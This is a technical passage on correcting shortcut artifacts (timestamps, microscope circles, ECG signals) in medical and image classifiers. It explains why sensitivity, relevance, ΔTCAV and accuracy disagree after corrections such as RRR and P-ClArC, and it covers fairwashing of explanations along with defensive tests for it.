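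The penalty weights fit this explanation. Pahde and colleagues chose λ = 10, the smallest value they tried, for two of the transformers and λ = 50 for the third. The convolutional image networks needed at least 10⁹. If a weak penalty had already brought the transformers' sensitivity to zero, a stronger one could not reduce it further. But the scale of the gradients also differs between architectures, so the weights alone don't establish the explanation.

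With a nonlinear head, the penalty can vanish even when *h* is exactly right. Let *s* be the position along *h*, with *s* = 0 for a clean image and *s* = 3 for the same image with a timestamp, and let *u* = *s*/3. Consider the output

$$\tilde f = 4(3u^2 - 2u^3), \qquad \frac{d\tilde f}{ds} = 8u(1-u).$$

The slope is zero at both positions, so the penalty is zero on both images, but the timestamp still raises the output from 0 to 4. Halfway between the positions, the slope is 2. Measuring the slope at intermediate points would therefore reveal the effect of the timestamp, which would be missed by measuring it only on the kinds of images used in training.

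RRR has a similar but looser connection to artifact relevance, because it penalises gradients at the masked pixels rather than their LRP relevance. A fall in relevance after RRR is therefore better evidence than a fall in sensitivity after RR-ClArC, but it is still not independent evidence.

### P-ClArC and its own direction

P-ClArC makes the sensitivity along its own CAV zero without any training, provided that researchers take the derivative before the projection. The projection is $a' = a - hh^\top(a-z)$, so its matrix of derivatives is $I - hh^\top$. By the chain rule, the sensitivity of the whole corrected head is

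$$\nabla_a \tilde f(a') \cdot h = \nabla_{a'}\tilde f(a')^\top (I - hh^\top)h = \nabla_{a'}\tilde f(a')^\top (h - h) = 0,$$

because *h* has length 1 and so $h^\top h = 1$. In other words, if the activations move a distance ε along *h*, the projection subtracts the same ε again. The derivation makes no assumption about the head or about what *h* represents. Projecting out a random direction would give zero sensitivity along that random direction, and the model could rely on the timestamp as much as before.

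Pahde and colleagues do not specify where they take the derivative for P-ClArC. They can't have taken it before the projection along the same CAV, because it would be exactly zero there, and they report sensitivities of 0.42, 0.04 and 0.16 for the transformers. A zero derivative would also give a ΔTCAV of 0.5 by their formula, and all their P-ClArC scores are lower.

In the earlier study by Dreyer and colleagues, P-ClArC does not change the weights of the ordinarily fine-tuned network, so measuring the head's gradient at the original activations should give the uncorrected model's TCAV score. On the bone-age data, however, the score changed from 0.86 to 0.66 in VGG16 and from 0.90 to 0.02 in EfficientNet-B0. Most likely, both studies measure the gradient at the head's input after the projection, which changes the activations but not the head. Testing with a different CAV from the one used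 for correction would also be consistent with these scores.

If the derivative is taken after the projection, the score describes how the head would respond to a movement that the projection prevents, so a high score can be harmless. For brightness in ResNet50, P-ClArC raised accuracy on brightened images from 44% to 76%, while ΔTCAV fell only from 0.33 to 0.30. A low score doesn't guarantee that the correction helped, either. The EfficientNet-B0 whose TCAV score fell to 0.02 became less accurate on brightened images, dropping from 44.3% to 35.1%.

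This reading also limits the argument about the transformers. A linear head has the same gradient everywhere, so P-ClArC should not have changed its sensitivity. But the sensitivity fell from 1.47 to 0.42 for the microscope circle, so the heads are probably not exactly linear, or the reported sensitivity is that of a probability. The two corrections are then only approximately equivalent, though their accuracies match closely. P-ClArC's failure still can't come from saturation along *h*.

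### Fewer false alarms and a higher ΔTCAV

The ECG results below include the false positive rate for left ventricular hypertrophy (LVH) on recordings with the constant signal inserted.

| Correction | False positive rate | Artifact relevance | ΔTCAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| RRR | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| RR-ClArC | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| P-ClArC | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.10 |

The two best corrections have the worst ΔTCAV scores. The most suspicious score is the 0.06 for the uncorrected network, because that network predicts LVH in 43% of the recordings without LVH. A measure that is close to its ideal value before correction has almost no room to improve, so the correction may have worked even if the measure doesn't fall afterwards.

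The starting score may be low because it includes many time steps that the artifact doesn't directly affect. Some figures in *Navigating Neural Space* suggest that the researchers count the sign of the sensitivity at every time step. If so, the artifact directly affects only about a tenth of the signs. Suppose all the signs in the first second are positive and half of the others are. The TCAV score is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, which gives a ΔTCAV of 0.05. That is close to the reported 0.06, although the match could be a coincidence.

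The rise to 0.09 may mean very little. With 100 independent recordings, a TCAV score near 0.5 has a standard error of 0.05, and most sensitivities can share a sign even when they are tiny. The score may also have crossed 0.5, which ΔTCAV wouldn't show because it measures only the distance from 0.5. In one of Dreyer and colleagues' P-ClArC results for VGG16, the TCAV score for a timestamp in ImageNet went from 0.63 to 0.37. ΔTCAV was 0.13 before and after the correction, while accuracy on timestamped images rose from 43.5% to 62.6%.

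The measures disagreed in a different way for RRR, which reduced the false positives somewhat but raised artifact relevance from 0.48 to 0.57. Artifact relevance is a share of the total, so it can rise while the artifact's own relevance falls, for example from 48 of 100 units to 40 of 70. If the mask includes all the leads, relevance that moved from the artifact to heartbeats in the same second would also still count as artifact relevance.

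RRR's loss may explain why it helped so little. If the network computes a separate probability *p* for each diagnosis from a logit *z*, then

$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial x} = (1-p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}.$$

In training, every recording with the constant signal has LVH, so the network probably gives LVH a probability near 1 for these recordings. At *p* = 0.99, the LVH gradient enters the loss at 1% of its full size, and its square at 0.01%. Diagnoses with probabilities near zero keep almost their full gradient, so the penalty would act mainly on them. Computing the penalty from logits would test this explanation. Reporting the relevance inside and outside the mask separately would show whether the denominator caused the rise.

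### Low relevance and a stubborn ΔTCAV

The VGG16 results show the opposite pattern, with RRR almost eliminating artifact relevance and greatly improving accuracy while ΔTCAV stayed well above zero. Each cell gives accuracy on artifact-inserted images, artifact relevance and ΔTCAV, in that order.

| Correction | Microscope circle (ISIC2019) | Timestamp (HyperKvasir) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.25, 0.45, 0.34 | 0.67, 0.26, 0.34 |
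| RRR, true masks | 0.73, 0.05, 0.20 | 0.96, 0.06, 0.30 |
| RRR, Otsu masks | 0.73, 0.08, 0.17 | 0.95, 0.07, 0.26 |
| RR-ClArC | 0.64, 0.28, 0.22 | 0.95, 0.13, 0.12 |
| P-ClArC | 0.58, 0.21, 0.27 | 0.88, 0.07, 0.05 |

With true masks, RRR penalizes relevance in the same region that the relevance test measures, so the low relevance could be only an effect of the penalty. The results with Otsu masks make this less likely. These masks overlapped poorly with the true mask of the microscope circle, but RRR trained with them still reduced relevance inside the true mask to 0.08. Accuracy, which is measured without a mask, improved as much as it did with true masks.

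ΔTCAV is therefore the measure that disagrees with the others. For the timestamp, it even ranks the corrections in the reverse order of their accuracy, with P-ClArC best and RRR with true masks worst. The most likely cause is that RRR made the sensitivities small but left most of their signs unchanged. The transformer results, which Pahde and colleagues report as sizes instead of signs, support this explanation. RRR reduced the sensitivity by 84% for the microscope circle and by 69% for the timestamp. Nobody has published the corresponding sizes for VGG16, so the explanation remains a conjecture for that network.

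The RRR-corrected VGG16 may also still rely partly on the circle. With true masks, its accuracy is 0.82 on clean images and 0.73 on images with the circle, though part of this gap may come from the circle covering some of the image.

### When accuracy is the misleading measure

Accuracy isn't always the measure to trust. Bareeva and colleagues applied P-ClArC to their two-class FunnyBirds networks, which they had trained to predict class 1 whenever the green box was present:

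| Network | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, with box | Artifact relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 98.8% → 40.1% | 12.1% → 100.0% | 28.6% → 17.9% |
| VGG16 | 98.8% → 59.9% | 27.3% → 0.0% | 22.7% → 11.8% |

Both networks had stopped distinguishing the classes, although on images with the box alone, ResNet18 would look like a complete success and VGG16 a complete failure. The percentages fit a test set of 33 class 0 birds with the box, 67 class 0 birds without it and 100 class 1 birds without it. ResNet18 classified all 33 birds with the box correctly, and 67 of the other 167, as it would if it assigned every bird to class 0. VGG16 classified none of the 33 correctly, and 100 of the 167, as it would if it assigned every bird to class 1. The reported F1 scores on clean images, 28.6% for ResNet18 and 37.5% for VGG16, also exactly match those of networks that always predict class 0 and class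 1, respectively.

Artifact relevance fell in both networks, so it didn't reveal the collapse. Accuracy for each class on clean images would have shown it immediately.

A milder problem is that accuracy can improve a lot when reliance falls only a little. Suppose a network predicts melanoma when its output is above 0, and an artifact adds 4 to that output. If benign lesions have outputs between −3.9 and −3.1 without the artifact, adding it turns them all into false alarms. Reducing the artifact's effect to 3 corrects all of these errors, although three quarters of the effect remains. This may partly explain what happened when Pahde and colleagues applied RRR with true masks to ResNet50. Accuracy on images with the microscope circle rose from 0.28 to 0.51, but artifact relevance only fell from 0.55 to 0.53, and ΔTCAV rose from 0.17 to 0.19.

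Predictions can also change when reliance has not fallen, as with the method that only moves the threshold for predicting a smile. Sztukiewicz, Stępka and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Fairness for the Right Reasons* that this method did not change the share of pixels in the necktie area whose relevance exceeds a cut-off. Raising the melanoma threshold for skin images would likewise reduce false alarms caused by timestamps, but the model would also miss more melanomas.

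The mean paired change in the logit distinguishes these cases. A new threshold leaves it unchanged, a partial correction reduces it partway, and a real correction brings it close to its value in a model trained without the artifact. It can also be close to zero in a collapsed network, so accuracy on clean images is needed too.

### Testing with something the correction did not use

If a correction uses a measure as its training loss, the corrected model should be tested with a direction, mask or method that the correction didn't use. The transformer results show how well this can work. For each correction, the table gives the measure closest to its own loss, the measure that the other correction targets, and accuracy on images with the artifact inserted.

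| Correction and artifact | Measure close to its loss | Other measure | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR-ClArC, microscope circle | sensitivity 1.47 → 0.00 | relevance 0.16 → 0.14 | 0.27 → 0.31 |
| RR-ClArC, timestamp | sensitivity 0.45 → 0.00 | relevance 0.21 → 0.21 | 0.42 → 0.42 |
| RRR, microscope circle | relevance 0.16 → 0.07 | sensitivity 1.47 → 0.24 | 0.27 → 0.59 |
| RRR, timestamp | relevance 0.21 → 0.12 | sensitivity 0.45 → 0.14 | 0.42 → 0.54 |

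After RR-ClArC, sensitivity suggests complete success, but relevance barely changes, which is consistent with the accuracy result. After RRR, sensitivity and relevance both fall, and accuracy improves. There are only four comparisons, but relevance alone would have been enough to detect RR-ClArC's failure.

Since refitting at the frozen layer gives the same CAV again after RR-ClArC, a better choice of new direction is the average paired reference direction $\bar d$ from fresh images, minus its part along the old CAV:

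$$r = \bar d - (h^\top \bar d)\,h .$$

In the earlier example, $\bar d$ = (3, 4) and *h* = (1, 0), so *r* = (0, 4). The corrected head with weights (0, 1) has a sensitivity of 0 along *h*, but *r* changes its output by 4, which is the entire remaining effect. The average can hide changes that differ between images, so it helps to compute the remainder for each pair too. For P-ClArC, researchers can insert the artifact into new images and run them through the whole corrected network, including the projection. Amplifying what remains of the artifact's direction can then show whether a suppressed association is still connected to the output.

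If a model was corrected using RRR with computed masks, evaluating it with hand-drawn masks makes the check more independent of the correction. Changing the relevance method also helps. For example, after a penalty on gradients, SHAP is more independent than Gradient×Input because it doesn't use gradients.

None of these tests is fully independent of the others. Sensitivity and many relevance maps both use gradients, so a saturated output can make both unreliable. Changing the artifact, for example by testing with rulers of a different colour, provides information that no new explanation method can get from the same images.

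### Explanations that someone has changed on purpose

The misleading results described so far were accidents of training or measurement, but people can also produce them deliberately. Fairwashing means making a biased model look fair by changing how it appears to reach its decisions. When Anders and colleagues proposed P-ClArC, they already knew of work showing that a model can be altered to produce almost any relevance map without changing its predictions.

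Real images make up only a tiny part of all possible combinations of pixel values, so a function can be zero on every real image and still have a nonzero gradient there. Adding such a function to a model leaves its predictions on those images unchanged, but it can change any explanation that uses gradients.

Suppose every timestamp has a printed frame just outside the mask, and a frame pixel *b* always has the same value as a timestamp pixel *t*. A model with the melanoma output *t* + *l*, where *l* stands for the lesion, makes the same predictions as one with the output *b* + *l*. Gradient×Input places the artifact's relevance inside the mask for the first model and outside it for the second. Someone could switch a model from *t* to *b* on purpose, but RRR could also do so by accident, since it penalises *t* and not *b*. Inserting the timestamp and its frame together changes both models'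 outputs equally, so a paired test detects the reliance in both.

*Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2023) later extended the problem to concepts. It describes attacks that change TCAV's output by perturbing the concept examples, without changing the model. The attacks can make polka dots seem important for recognising zebras, or make stripes seem unimportant.

If an attacker shifts the activations of every artifact example by *v*, the difference between the group means, which defines a pattern CAV, also shifts by *v*. With a gradient of (1, 1) and a CAV of (2, 0), the sensitivity before scaling is 2. A shift of (0, −2) changes the CAV to (2, −2) and the sensitivity to 0, although the model has not changed. A classifier may still separate the altered examples from the clean ones as easily as before, so high detection accuracy would not expose the attack.

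A hospital that receives a corrected model from a vendor can test it by inserting artifacts into its own images and measuring the change in the output. It should not rely on the vendor's maps, masks or concept examples, which are much easier to fake without changing the model's behaviour.

### From a conflict to the next test

In the table below, "established" means that the diagnosis follows from a formula or from the published counts. "Conjecture" means that it fits the results but nobody has tested it on the networks concerned.

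| Pattern of results | Likely cause | Next test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero sensitivity after RR-ClArC, but almost as many errors (vision transformers) | The artifact acts through directions outside the CAV | Split each paired change into parts along and outside the CAV | Conjecture, supported by the P-ClArC results |
| Zero sensitivity along P-ClArC's own CAV, measured before the projection | The projection forces it to be zero | Mean paired change on fresh images | Established |
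| High ΔTCAV after P-ClArC, but far fewer errors (ResNet50, brightness) | The test measures the unchanged head after the projection | Repeat the test with the derivative's location stated, and measure the paired change | Conjecture |
| ΔTCAV near zero before correction, and higher after it, while false positives fall (ECG) | Signs from unaffected time steps dilute the score, and the rise is noise | Mean absolute sensitivity in the first second, with standard errors | Conjecture |
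| Artifact relevance rises while false positives fall (ECG, RRR) | Relevance outside the mask fell faster | Relevance inside and outside the mask, reported separately | Conjecture |
| Relevance and errors fall, but ΔTCAV stays high (VGG16, RRR) | The sensitivities are smaller but have kept their signs | Mean absolute sensitivity, compared with a model trained without the artifact | Conjecture |
| Accuracy with the artifact goes to 0% or 100%, and clean accuracy collapses (FunnyBirds, P-ClArC) | The network assigns every image to one class | Accuracy for each class on clean images | Established |
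| Predictions change, but relevance maps stay exactly the same (threshold method) | Only the decision threshold has moved | Mean paired change in the logit | Established |
| Accuracy improves, but relevance and ΔTCAV hardly change (ResNet50, RRR) | A small drop in the artifact's effect moved many images across the decision boundary | Mean paired change in the logit | Conjecture |
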